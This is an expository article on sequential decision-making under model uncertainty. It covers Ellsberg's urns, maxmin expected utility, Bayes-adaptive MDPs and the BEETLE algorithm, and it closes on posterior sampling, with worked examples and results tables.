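# Learning Under Ambiguity: Bayesian and Robust Approaches to Model Uncertainty in Sequential Decisions

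## Known odds, unknown odds and decisions made in sequence

Learning under ambiguity is the study of how an agent should act repeatedly when it does not know the probabilities that govern the results of its actions. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Examples are an investor moving savings between shares and bonds and a robot working in a building it has never seen. Each acts, observes something, revises its beliefs and has to act again while still uncertain. In this field, a *model* is a full description of how observations and rewards come about, and usually several models fit what the agent has seen.

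The agent can respond to that in two broad ways. It can assign probabilities to the models, starting from a *prior* distribution before it sees any data, and choose the action that does best on average. Or it can keep a set of candidate models without weighting them, and choose the action with the best worst-case result across the set. The case for taking the second approach seriously began with a thought experiment about two urns.

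### Ellsberg's two urns

In his 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls, each ball red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour. The other holds an unknown mix, with anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. A bet on a colour pays 100 dollars if a ball of that colour is drawn and nothing otherwise. People typically do not care which colour they bet on within either urn. However, most prefer the urn with the known mix when betting on red, and most also prefer it when betting on black.

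No single probability fits both preferences. Let $p$ be the probability that such a person gives to red in the unknown urn:

- preferring the known urn for red means $p < 1/2$;
- preferring the known urn for black means $1 - p < 1/2$, so $p > 1/2$.

All four bets have the same two payoffs and differ only in the chance of winning, so a dislike of gambling does not explain the pattern.

Ellsberg gathered the answers through informal questioning. A small minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which is contradictory in the same way. Epstein and Schneider (2010) point out in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets* that laboratory experiments have since confirmed the majority pattern many times. Ellsberg's report was hard to dismiss because of who gave the answers. The statistician Leonard Savage had proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as though maximising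 expected utility under one probability distribution. One of those axioms, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two options pay the same in some event, the size of that payoff should not affect the choice between them. The urn preferences break the axioms, and by Ellsberg's account Savage himself was among those who still wanted to keep their choices after thinking the conflict over. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu were among those who stuck to the axioms.

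A little evidence does not remove the preference either. Ellsberg asked people to imagine that they had already drawn one ball of each colour from the unknown urn, or two of each. They became somewhat less reluctant to bet on that urn, but would still pay much less for the bet than for one on the known urn.

These choices illustrate the difference between *risk*, where the agent knows the probabilities, as with the 50-50 urn, and *ambiguity*, where the agent does not know or does not trust them. Ellsberg tied ambiguity to the amount and reliability of a person's information and how far its sources agree. He expected to find it in, for example, the results of research or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. The economist Frank Knight had drawn a similar line in 1921, and had also imagined a man facing an urn of unknown proportions. But Knight thought the man would have to act as if the chances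 were equal, which most of Ellsberg's respondents declined to do. Recent work adds a third category, *misspecification*, which is the possibility that the truth lies outside every model the agent has in mind. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) follows this now common usage. Misspecification cannot occur with the urn, because one of 101 compositions must be the right one, but it is common outside the laboratory.

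### One prior, revised by Bayes' rule

Savage's agent ranks each option $f$ by its expected utility,

$$U(f) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

where $s$ runs over the possible states of the world, $p(s)$ is the probability of each and $u(f(s))$ is the utility of what the option pays there. When the agent is unsure which model holds, $p$ is itself an average. Write $\theta$ for a model, $\mu(\theta)$ for its prior probability and $\ell(s \mid \theta)$ for its *likelihood*, the probability that the model assigns to observing $s$. Then $p(s) = \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,\ell(s \mid \theta)$. After the agent observes $s$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*:

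$$\mu(\theta \mid s) = \frac{\mu(\theta)\,\ell(s \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \mu(\theta')\,\ell(s \mid \theta')}.$$

Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, use an urn small enough to work by hand. It holds five balls. Two are black, two are white, and the toss of a fair coin settled the colour of the fifth. So the urn contains either three black balls or two, with probability 1/2 each, and the chance of drawing black is 1/2. Suppose that a black ball comes out and goes back in. The posterior probability of three black balls is

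$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac35}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac35 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac25} = \frac35,$$

and the chance that the next ball is black rises to $\tfrac35\cdot\tfrac35 + \tfrac25\cdot\tfrac25 = 0.52$. A second black ball lifts the posterior to 9/13. Over many draws the agent becomes practically certain of the fifth ball's colour.

An agent who applies the same method to Ellsberg's unknown urn, giving equal weight to all 101 possible compositions, assigns red a probability of exactly 1/2. This is the same as in the known urn, so the agent has no reason to prefer either urn for a single bet. If the ball is replaced after each draw, the probability of a second red ball after a first is 0.67 in the unknown urn but still 0.5 in the known one. An agent who can choose a colour again before a second bet should therefore prefer the unknown urn, because its first draw is informative, whereas Ellsberg's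 respondents tended to prefer the known urn.

### A set of priors and its worst member

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied the best-known formal alternative. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986) they suggested that a person facing the unknown urn has too little information to form one prior, and so entertains a set of them, $C$, and values each option by the least favourable:

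$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

Under this rule, called *maxmin expected utility*, the agent picks the option whose minimum expected utility is highest. We can apply it to the urns by assigning a utility of 1 to 100 dollars and 0 to nothing, and using Epstein and Schneider's illustrative set, in which the probability of red in the unknown urn ranges from 1/3 to 2/3.

| Bet | Least favourable probability of red | Value |
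|---|---|---|
| Red, unknown urn | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black, unknown urn | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Either colour, known urn | 1/2 (the only one) | 1/2 |

The agent prefers the known urn for both colours, without contradiction, because it uses a different probability for each bet. Oddly, it values the red bet and the black bet at a third each, even though holding both guarantees 100 dollars, which is worth 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, as Savage had derived his. Under the standard independence axiom, an agent who prefers $f$ to $g$ must also prefer a random mixture of $f$ and any third option $h$ to a mixture of $g$ and $h$ with the same probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when $h$ is constant, meaning that it gives the same prospect in every state. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of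 them is at least as good as either. Together with the usual conditions of order, continuity and monotonicity, these axioms hold exactly when the formula above reproduces the agent's choices for some utility function and some closed, convex set $C$. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent among all options.

Mixing helps because bets on red and black hedge each other. If a fair coin decides which colour to back in the unknown urn, the chance of winning is $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12(1-p) = \tfrac12$, whatever the chance $p$ of drawing red, so the ambiguity is gone. This is also a good argument for the critic, since anyone free to toss the coin can turn the unknown urn into the known one, and it is then hard to see why a bet on the known urn should be worth more. Ellsberg was aware of this and framed his questions so that nobody could choose both colour and urn. The objection is strong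 for urns but weaker for, say, a choice of medical treatment, where no opposite bet is available.

A more common complaint is that planning for the worst is paranoid. If $C$ contained every probability from 0 to 1, a bet on the unknown urn would be worth nothing. Epstein and Schneider reply that the rule does not require so wide a set, since a person may know that every composition is possible and still reason with the range from 1/3 to 2/3. If the set has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. The rule also differs from considering only the worst *payoff*. Every bet in the experiment pays nothing at worst, so someone who looked only at worst payoffs would be indifferent between the urns. Ellsberg described his respondents more mildly, as not expecting the worst but acting as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimates implied.

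The reply is sound, but it depends heavily on the choice of $C$, and an agent cannot use the axioms to decide how wide to make it. The set can represent either the agent's own unsettled beliefs or the distributions that are possible in a given statistical problem. Gilboa and Schmeidler observe that, on the second reading, their axioms lead to the minimax rule that Abraham Wald had proposed for statistics in 1950.

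### When one decision leads to the next

An urn bet ends with the draw, but most decisions of interest change the situation in which the agent decides next. The usual formal model of such problems is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It depends only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything in the past that matters for the future.

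Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery. If the battery runs flat, the robot receives a reward of −3 and somebody has to rescue it, after which the battery is high again.

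The robot's aim is a high total of rewards over time. Where the task has no natural end, the standard objective, used for instance in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025), is the expected *discounted return*, the average value of

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected return that any way of acting can achieve from state $s$. These values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

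$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

In words, the value of a state is the value of its best action, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The equation breaks a long plan into single steps, each chosen as if the later ones were already solved.

Some illustrative numbers show it at work. Let a search bring in 2 cans and a wait 1, let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let a search on a high battery leave it high half the time. Call $q$ the chance that a search on a low battery ends without a rescue. If the robot always recharges when low, the high state is worth 13.79 and the low state $0.9 \times 13.79 = 12.41$. Searching once on a low battery instead is worth

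$$q\,(2 + 0.9 \times 12.41) + (1-q)(-3 + 0.9 \times 13.79) = 13.17\,q + 9.41\,(1-q),$$

which exceeds 12.41 when $q$ is above about 0.80. A robot that knows $q$ therefore knows what to do.

The environment's probabilities are usually unknown, as Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* when setting out the same objective. Suppose that $q$ is either 0.95 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average is 0.775, just under the threshold, so a robot that put the average into the Bellman equation would recharge every time, for a value of 12.41. Another plan is to search on a low battery until the first rescue, then always recharge. This is worth 16.35 if $q$ is 0.95 and 10.79 if $q$ is 0.6, for a mean of 13.57. It does better because the robot responds to evidence, continuing to search while its successes suggest that $q$ is high and stopping when a rescue suggests that $q$ is low.

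When the transition probabilities are unknown, each action affects what the agent learns as well as its reward and next state. Searching on a low battery yields evidence about $q$, but recharging does not. The battery level alone is also no longer enough to choose an action, since two robots with equally low batteries but different records of rescue may have good reason to act differently.

The robot example also shows the difference between averaging over the models an agent thinks possible and guarding against the worst of a set. Averaging favours the trial plan, 13.57 to 12.41, and would favour it under any prior that gives $q = 0.95$ a probability of at least 0.3, but this answer is only as good as the prior. Guarding against the worst favours recharging, which is worth 12.41 whatever the value of $q$, while the trial could be worth as little as 10.79. Recharging therefore gives up a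 likely gain to avoid a loss that the true value of $q$ may rule out.

Two traditions have worked on this question, for a long time in different vocabularies. One grew in economics and statistics, from Savage, Wald and Ellsberg to Gilboa and Schmeidler, and usually starts from axioms about choices between bets. Epstein and Schneider extended it to learning, with urns whose contents may change between draws. The other grew in control engineering and machine learning, and starts from the problem of computing a plan for a machine. Control engineers speak of a controller and a controlled system, while Sutton and Barto speak of an agent and its environment. Both traditions use averaging and worst-case reasoning. In the second, for example, Bayesian methods in machine learning put a prior over MDPs, and control has a robust form of the Bellman equation that uses the least favourable transition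 probabilities in a set. Ideas have also passed between the traditions, most visibly when the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control into economics around 2001.

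## The case for averaging: a prior over models and a plan that includes learning

The can-collecting robot's plan of searching on a low battery until its first rescue was one of many, and Bayesian reinforcement learning is a method for finding the best of them. In reinforcement learning, agents learn how to act from the rewards their actions bring. In the encyclopedia entry *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart (2017) defines the Bayesian version as one in which the agent uses its record of past states and actions to compute a posterior distribution over whatever it does not know, usually the transition probabilities.

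The idea predates its name. In the 1950s Richard Bellman applied dynamic programming, which solves a problem backward from its last step, to *bandit* problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown payoffs. Others in operations research extended the method to problems with several states, and J. J. Martin's 1967 book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* surveys that work. Control engineers studied much the same problem under the name "dual control". Most later work uses the formulation in Michael Duff's 2002 doctoral thesis.

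*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a survey chapter by Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, including Poupart, presents the case for the Bayesian approach. Learning from scratch is impractical in most real problems because there are too many unknown parameters to estimate. A prior lets the designer supply existing knowledge, so the agent needs fewer trials and does not have to suffer a disaster several times to learn to avoid it. The agent also keeps a whole distribution over models instead of a single best guess, so it can work out the value of further information. The chapter criticises planning for the worst model in a set because the resulting plans are over-conservative. A Bayesian agent in effect turns ambiguity into risk by treating its uncertainty about the model like uncertainty about a coin toss.

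### Beliefs as counts

Suppose that action $a$ in state $s$ can lead to several next states $s'$, with unknown probabilities $\theta_{s,a,s'}$ that add up to one. The usual way to express a belief about such a list of probabilities is a *Dirichlet distribution*, whose density is proportional to

$$\prod_{s'} \theta_{s,a,s'}^{\,n_{s,a,s'}-1}.$$

The numbers $n_{s,a,s'}$ are positive, and $n_{s,a,s'}-1$ can be read as the number of times the agent has seen that transition, or the designer imagines having seen it. If every $n_{s,a,s'}$ equals 1, the density is flat and the agent favors no set of transition probabilities over another. With only two possible outcomes, the distribution is called a *Beta* distribution.

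Updating takes almost no work. The likelihood of the transition the agent has just observed is $\theta_{s,a,s'}$ itself, and multiplying the density by it raises one exponent by one. Bayes' rule therefore amounts to adding one to a count. The probability the agent should give to the next transition, averaged over everything it believes possible, is that transition's share of the counts:

$$\bar P(s' \mid s,a,n) = \frac{n_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''} n_{s,a,s''}}.$$

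In the robot example, the unknown is the chance that a search on a low battery ends without a rescue. A robot with no prior evidence starts with counts of (1, 1), which give a probability of 1/2. After three safe searches and one rescue, the counts are (4, 2) and the probability is 2/3. A designer who had watched a similar robot complete nine out of ten searches could start this one at (10, 2), and the same four searches would bring the counts to (13, 3) and the probability to 0.81.

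### An MDP with the belief inside the state

A learning robot needs more than its battery level to choose an action, so Duff put the belief into the state. The result is the *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, which Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, define as follows:

- A state is a pair $(s, n)$, often called a *hyper-state*, of the physical state and all the counts.
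- The actions and rewards are those of the original problem.
- From $(s,n)$, action $a$ leads with probability $\bar P(s' \mid s,a,n)$ to the pair $(s', n')$, where $n'$ is $n$ with one added to the count for the transition that occurred.

The hyper-state contains everything in the past that matters, so the Markov property holds again and the Bellman equation applies:

$$V(s,n) = \max_a \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a,n)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s',n')\big].$$

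The agent knows the MDP in this equation completely, even though it did not know the original one, because the belief updates by a fixed rule and the averaged probabilities follow from the counts. The learning problem has become a planning problem with many more states. A policy that solves it is called *Bayes-optimal*. Such a policy still earns less on average than an agent who knew the true model would, because it uses some of its actions to learn about the model.

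The construction assumes that the unknown probabilities stay fixed while the agent learns. It also assumes that the rewards are known, but this is a smaller restriction because the agent can treat an unknown reward with finitely many possible values as part of the state it predicts.

### Two arms and three pulls

A problem with a single physical state shows the equation at work. A safe arm pays 1 with probability 0.5. A second arm pays 1 with a probability that is either 0.2 or 0.7, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. (This prior has two points, so the belief is one number instead of a pair of counts, but the method is the same.) The agent wants the highest expected total over a fixed number of pulls, without discounting. Bayes' rule gives its beliefs about the unknown arm:

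| Results from the unknown arm | Probability that it is the 0.7 arm | Chance that the next pull pays |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| One success | 0.778 | 0.589 |
| One failure | 0.273 | 0.336 |
| Two successes | 0.925 | 0.662 |
| One success, one failure | 0.568 | 0.484 |

With one pull left the agent should take the safe arm, since 0.5 is more than 0.45. With two left, it could try the unknown arm and then stay with it after a success or go to the safe arm after a failure. That is worth

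$$0.45 + 0.45 \times 0.589 + 0.55 \times 0.5 = 0.99,$$

just short of the 1.00 from two safe pulls.

With three pulls left the answer changes. Suppose the first pull of the unknown arm succeeds. Pulling it again, and a third time only if the second pull also pays, is worth $0.589 + 0.589 \times 0.662 + 0.411 \times 0.5 = 1.184$. After a failure the agent takes two safe pulls, worth 1. So trying the unknown arm first is worth

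$$0.45 + 0.45 \times 1.184 + 0.55 \times 1 = 1.533,$$

against 1.50 for three safe pulls.

The arm's mean is still below the safe arm's, but there is now more time to use a discovery. Trying the arm always lowers expected reward on that pull by 0.05. A success, which has probability 0.45, then improves on the safe arm by 0.089 if one pull remains and by 0.184 if two remain. The average gains are therefore 0.040 and 0.083, and only the second exceeds the 0.05 loss.

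### Why there is no exploration bonus

Many learning algorithms have to push the agent toward actions it knows little about, for instance by adding a bonus to the estimated value of those actions. The calculation above needed no bonus, and Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues (2006), in *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain why by comparing two equations. The first is the Bellman equation over hyper-states. The second replaces its last term, $V(s',n')$, with $V(s',n)$, so the agent plans as though its belief will never change. An agent that follows the second equation still updates its counts as it acts, but it ignores future updates when it plans. It values every future pull of the unknown arm at 0.45, so it never tries that arm. The incentive to explore therefore comes entirely from the updated belief $n'$ in the first equation.

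*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a Bayesian agent explores when the expected benefit of resolving its uncertainty exceeds the expected loss from the exploratory action. An observation that involves no such loss never lowers the agent's expected reward.

A bonus can only approximate this. One well-known version, which Richard Dearden and colleagues proposed in the late 1990s, adds to each action's expected value the expected gain from learning its true value immediately. With one pull left in the two-arm problem, the unknown arm has a 0.5 probability of being better than the safe one by 0.2, so the bonus is 0.1 and the arm's score rises to 0.55. That beats the safe arm, even though no pulls will remain in which to use the information. This is a harsh test, because the rule was meant for problems without a fixed end. Still, Ghavamzadeh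 and colleagues note that the bonus is an upper bound on the value of one exploratory step. Adding an upper bound can lead to too much exploring.

### The shape of the value function

The two-arm problem also shows the form that the solution takes. Call the plan of pulling the unknown arm until its first failure the trial plan, and suppose that the arm pays with probability $\theta$. The first pull is worth $\theta$, a failure leads to two safe pulls worth 1 together, and a success leads to the two later pulls described above. The total is

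$$\theta + (1-\theta) + \theta\big[\theta + \theta^2 + \tfrac12(1-\theta)\big] = 1 + \tfrac12\theta + \tfrac12\theta^2 + \theta^3.$$

The plan is worth 1.938 if $\theta$ is 0.7 and 1.128 if $\theta$ is 0.2, which average to the 1.533 found before. If the agent's probability for 0.7 is $w$, the plan is worth $1.128 + 0.81w$. Three safe pulls are worth 1.5 whatever $w$ is, so the plan is the better choice when $w$ is above about 0.46, and the safe pulls are better below that.

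Poupart and colleagues proved that this pattern holds in any Bayes-adaptive MDP with finitely many states and actions and a finite horizon. The optimal value function is the upper envelope of a set of functions, each linear in the belief and given by a polynomial in the unknown transition probabilities. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, every plan is worth zero, which is a polynomial. To add an earlier step, we discount the polynomial already found for each possible next state, add the reward, multiply by the unknown probability $\theta_{s,a,s'}$ of getting there, and sum over next states, which gives another polynomial.

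This was useful because researchers had known that the value function was made of linear pieces but had no compact way to write them down. But each added step can still multiply the number of terms in a polynomial by the number of physical states, $|S|$, so the number of terms can grow exponentially with the horizon. The number of reachable hyper-states can also grow exponentially. If every state can lead to every other, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues find $|S|^t$ reachable hyper-states at horizon $t$, which is nearly ten million for five states and ten steps.

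### BEETLE

Poupart and colleagues built an approximate algorithm on the theorem and named it BEETLE, for Bayesian Exploration Exploitation Tradeoff in LEarning. It does its heavy work before the agent starts to act:

1. Simulate several runs of a random or default policy and keep a sample of the pairs of state and belief that come up.
2. At each sampled pair, carry out the Bellman step. For each action and next state, choose the existing polynomial that is worth most under the updated belief; then choose the best action and build the new polynomial from these pieces.
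3. Replace the new polynomial by the closest combination of a fixed set of simple terms, so that the number of terms stops growing. The sampled beliefs supply these terms, because beliefs and value polynomials are made of the same kind of product.
4. Repeat, one step further from the end each time.

Once the agent is running, it only adds to its counts and uses the stored polynomials to choose an action. This took under 0.3 seconds in the experiments, while the preparation took between two minutes and a little over two hours.

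The experiments used two test problems. The first, the *chain*, has five states in a row. One action moves the agent forward and gives no reward until the far end, where it gives 10 each time. The other gives 2 and sends the agent back to the start. Each action has the other's effect with probability 0.2. The second problem came from a system that gives spoken prompts to people with cognitive disabilities as they wash their hands, and that has to learn how each user responds. The experiments varied how much the agent had to learn, and compared BEETLE with a rule that always acts on the average model and so plans as though no further learning will occur. The figures are average total rewards over 1,000 steps, starting from a uniform prior.

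| Problem | Unknown parameters | Best possible with the true model | Acting on the average model | BEETLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 3677 | 3642 | 3650 |
| Chain | 2 | 3677 | 3257 | 3648 |
| Chain | 40 | 3677 | 3078 | 1754 |
| Handwashing | 4 | 1153 | 1133 | 1146 |
| Handwashing | 8 | 1153 | 991 | 1082 |
| Handwashing | 270 | 1083 | 297 | 385 |

With one unknown in the chain, both actions reveal it equally well, so exploring is unnecessary and the two methods tie. With two unknowns, exploration matters, and BEETLE comes close to the best possible score while the simpler rule does not. With 40 unknowns, the simpler rule scores much higher than BEETLE. Planning for learning is better in principle, but a rough approximation to the better plan can do worse than an exact solution of the cruder one. The BEETLE paper attributes the failure to the difficulty of preparing a policy that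 is good for every possible model.

They then gave BEETLE better priors by adding imaginary observations in proportion to the true probabilities. In the hardest handwashing problem, a weight of 20 raised the score from 385 to 1056, close to the maximum. In the hardest chain problem the scores were erratic, at 3453, 2034 and 3656 for weights of 10, 20 and 30. Because these priors were built from the true probabilities, the experiment gives an idea of how much a good prior helps, but not of whether a designer is likely to have one.

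### What optimality assumes

Vlassis and colleagues note that the Bayes-optimal policy gives the best trade-off between earning reward and learning only if the prior is accurate and the computation is exact, "which is rarely the case in practice".

The two-arm problem shows how much can depend on the prior. An agent that assigns probability 0.50 to the uncertain arm being the 0.7 one should try it. At 0.45 the agent should stay with the safe arm, and since that arm gives no information about the other, it will never find out if it was wrong. Few designers could justify choosing one of these priors over the other. Near the crossing point, the two plans are worth almost the same to an agent that believes its prior, but if the arm really is the 0.7 one, avoiding it forgoes 0.438 in expected reward over three pulls. Priors that are badly wrong, or that leave out the truth altogether, are a larger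 subject discussed later.

### Approximations in 2025 and 2026

Exact computation is still possible when the unknowns are few. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) uses it in training language models. In GRPO, the model attempts each question several times, and the update favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. The paper treats each question as an arm with an unknown success rate and a uniform Beta prior. To decide which question should get the next attempt, it solves the Bellman equation over counts of right and wrong attempts once, before training, and stores the solution as a lookup table.

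Accuracy was higher than with standard GRPO in all 14 combinations of model and test, by 0.15 to 11.2 percentage points, for the same total number of attempts. Standard GRPO gives every question an equal share of the attempts, so a simpler rule for dividing them unevenly might have produced some of the gain. The number of belief states also limits how far the method can scale. The paper puts it at $N^{2B}$ for $B$ questions and $N$ attempts, which is about 65,000 for two questions and 16 attempts, and more than four billion for four questions.

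For larger problems, the agent can plan from its current belief alone. The simplest such planner builds a tree of every hyper-state the agent could reach in the next few steps, which is feasible only for very short horizons. Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP) instead grows the tree by random simulation and concentrates on promising branches. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) extends BAMCP to continuous states and to tasks written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "visit A, then B, and never enter C".

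Another option is to train a neural network to do the updating. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026), which calls the exact calculation "hopelessly intractable", uses a network to turn the agent's history into an approximate belief, then simulates possible futures in which that belief keeps changing. In a small grid world with unknown rewards, simulating more futures and looking further ahead clearly improved the agent's results. When the task was to find the best point of an unknown function, more simulation made the results slightly worse. The comparison method failed to learn at all in this set-up, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether *VariBASed* is better than the alternatives.

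Beliefs produced by a trained network have faults that beliefs based on counts do not. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) identifies two in the variational methods that VariBASeD also uses. The network's quick estimate may be worse than the best belief its formula allows, and training may settle on a belief that hardly responds to the data. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a related claim about transformers, the type of network behind language models. Transformers can learn from many practice bandits to predict the best arm in a new one. In theory, with a large enough network and unlimited practice data, they should choose as if they were drawing a model from the exact posterior.

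One test shuffled the record of pulls, which should leave the choice probabilities unchanged because the counts stay the same. The networks consistently failed it. Versions that also predicted rewards failed a second test, which checked that choice probabilities do not drift on average when an agent imagines its own future data. Yet the networks often earned nearly as much as an exact Bayesian method. Good results in ordinary cases are therefore weak evidence that a network is doing Bayesian updating, which matters to anyone relying on the theory's guarantees.

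*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison with worst-case methods. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a fixed set of past data before it acts. Most methods penalise actions that the data do not cover, which is roughly a way of guarding against the worst model that fits the data. The paper's first example is much like the one above. The agent has 100 pulls to divide between a familiar arm that pays with probability 0.5 and a new arm that never appears in the data. With a large enough penalty, the agent stays with the familiar arm however good the new one is. The Bayesian agent tries the new arm and then commits to the better of the two. Its gain when the new arm is better is much larger than its loss when the new arm is worse.

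The full algorithm, NEUBAY, uses 100 learned models of the environment as a stand-in for the posterior and trains an agent with memory on simulated runs, each generated by one of those models. It set the best score on record on 7 of 33 data sets but was not the best overall. It averaged 80.1 on simulated walking and running tasks from the D4RL benchmark, against 83.6 for the best conservative method, and 28.8 against 64.9 on maze navigation. It ranked among the best methods on 5 of the 11 data sets that came from poor behaviour and 5 of the 7 medium-quality sets with fairly wide coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 medium-quality sets with narrow coverage. Adding a light penalty for uncertainty barely changed the D4RL average, while a heavy one cut it to 57.4. Averaging seems to help when there is better behaviour to find outside the data and the learned models are good enough to represent it.

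Some approximations are closer to the principle than others. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies posterior averaging to reasoning by language models. Each candidate answer to a question stands for a possible environment, and the value of a reasoning step is its average over the candidates, weighted by the model's belief in each. *EUBRL* (2025) holds the belief fixed while planning and revises it afterwards. This is the average-model rule from the chain experiments, which gives no incentive to explore, so *EUBRL* adds one based on a measure of the agent's uncertainty.

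*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) observes that the full Bayes-adaptive problem is intractable even in very simple environments, with few exceptions. The best-known exception is a class of bandit problems that John Gittins solved in the 1970s. An agent can avoid much of the difficulty by revising its plan only occasionally and acting between revisions as if one plausible model were true. Malcolm Strens proposed an algorithm of this kind in 2000, and it is the basis of posterior sampling.

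## Posterior sampling: acting on one model drawn from the posterior

Strens's algorithm extends an idea that William Thompson published in 1933 for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The agent draws one possible payoff for each option from its posterior, picks the option with the highest drawn payoff, updates the posterior with the result and repeats. It does this without working out how much it could learn from each option. Most researchers call this rule *Thompson sampling*. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) also calls it *probability matching*, because the agent chooses each option with the probability that it is the best.

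In the two-arm problem from the previous section, the agent starts out believing that the unknown arm's success rate is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.2, so it pulls that arm with probability 0.5. This probability rises to 0.778 after one success, or falls to 0.273 after one failure. As evidence accumulates, nearly every draw favours the same arm, so exploration fades without an explicit bonus or a schedule for reducing it.

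### One model for a whole trial

Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to MDPs, so that each draw is a complete model of the environment:

1. For each pair of state and action, keep a posterior over the transition probabilities and the average reward.
2. At the start of a trial, draw one value for every unknown. Together these values make up one MDP.
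3. Solve that MDP by dynamic programming, as if it were known to be true.
4. Follow the resulting policy until the trial ends, recording every transition and reward.
5. Update the posterior and return to step 2.

The agent solves the drawn model as an ordinary planning problem over the physical states, so it avoids the huge number of hyper-states in the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Strens reduced the work further by starting each calculation from the solution for the best-fitting model, which the agent keeps up to date anyway.

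The lecture slides *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning (or Posterior Sampling for RL)* (Strens, 2023) use the example of finding a route while still learning the map. The agent samples a complete map that fits what it has seen, finds the shortest path on it and sets off. If the sampled map shows a passage where there is a wall, the agent discovers the wall, and later maps include it.

### Why the agent keeps its hypothesis

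Richard Dearden and colleagues had earlier sampled models too, but they resampled as often as possible. Strens argued for keeping each sampled model, so that the agent follows a consistent line of exploration long enough to test it.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example in which drawing a model once per trial works far better than drawing one at every step. An agent starts in the middle of a row of $2N+1$ states and has $N$ steps per trial. It knows that the reward is at one of the two ends, each equally likely. If it draws a model once per trial, it walks straight to one end and learns where the reward is in a single trial. If it draws at every step, it in effect tosses a coin for each move, and reaches an end only if all $N$ tosses agree. The chance of that in any trial is 1 in 512 for $N=10$, and about 1 in 524,000 for $N=20$.

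This example is extreme because the agent learns nothing useful along the way. In the tutorial's simulations with a vague prior over all transitions and rewards, redrawing at every step did less badly but was still worse than redrawing once per trial. The difference grew with the length of the row.

For tasks with no natural trials, Strens suggested keeping a model for roughly as many steps as the agent needs to plan ahead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses this rule in a much more general class of environments. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) borrows a different rule from a rival algorithm, in which the agent draws a new model once the number of visits to any state-action pair has doubled. The agent then keeps its models for longer as it gains experience. *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*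 (2017) also varies how long the agent keeps a model.

### Chain, Loop and Maze

Strens tested the algorithm on three standard problems. *Chain* is the five-state problem later used to test BEETLE. In *Loop*, two loops of five steps share a starting state. One gives a reward of 1 per circuit and is easy to complete. The other gives a reward of 2, but a single wrong action on it sends the agent back to the start. In *Maze*, which has 264 states, the agent collects up to three flags on the way to a goal and sometimes slips sideways.

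A phase was 1,000 steps in Chain and Loop and 20,000 in Maze. The figures below are rewards per phase, averaged over 256 runs each for Chain and Loop and 16 for Maze. Semi-uniform Q-learning learns action values without a model and occasionally acts at random. Heuristic dynamic programming solves the best-fitting model and sometimes tries the action it has taken least.

| Problem | Method | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 8 |
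|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (optimum 3677) | Semi-uniform Q-learning | 1594 | 1597 | 1602 |
| | Heuristic dynamic programming | 2855 | 3450 | 3635 |
| | Posterior sampling | 3158 | 3611 | 3643 |
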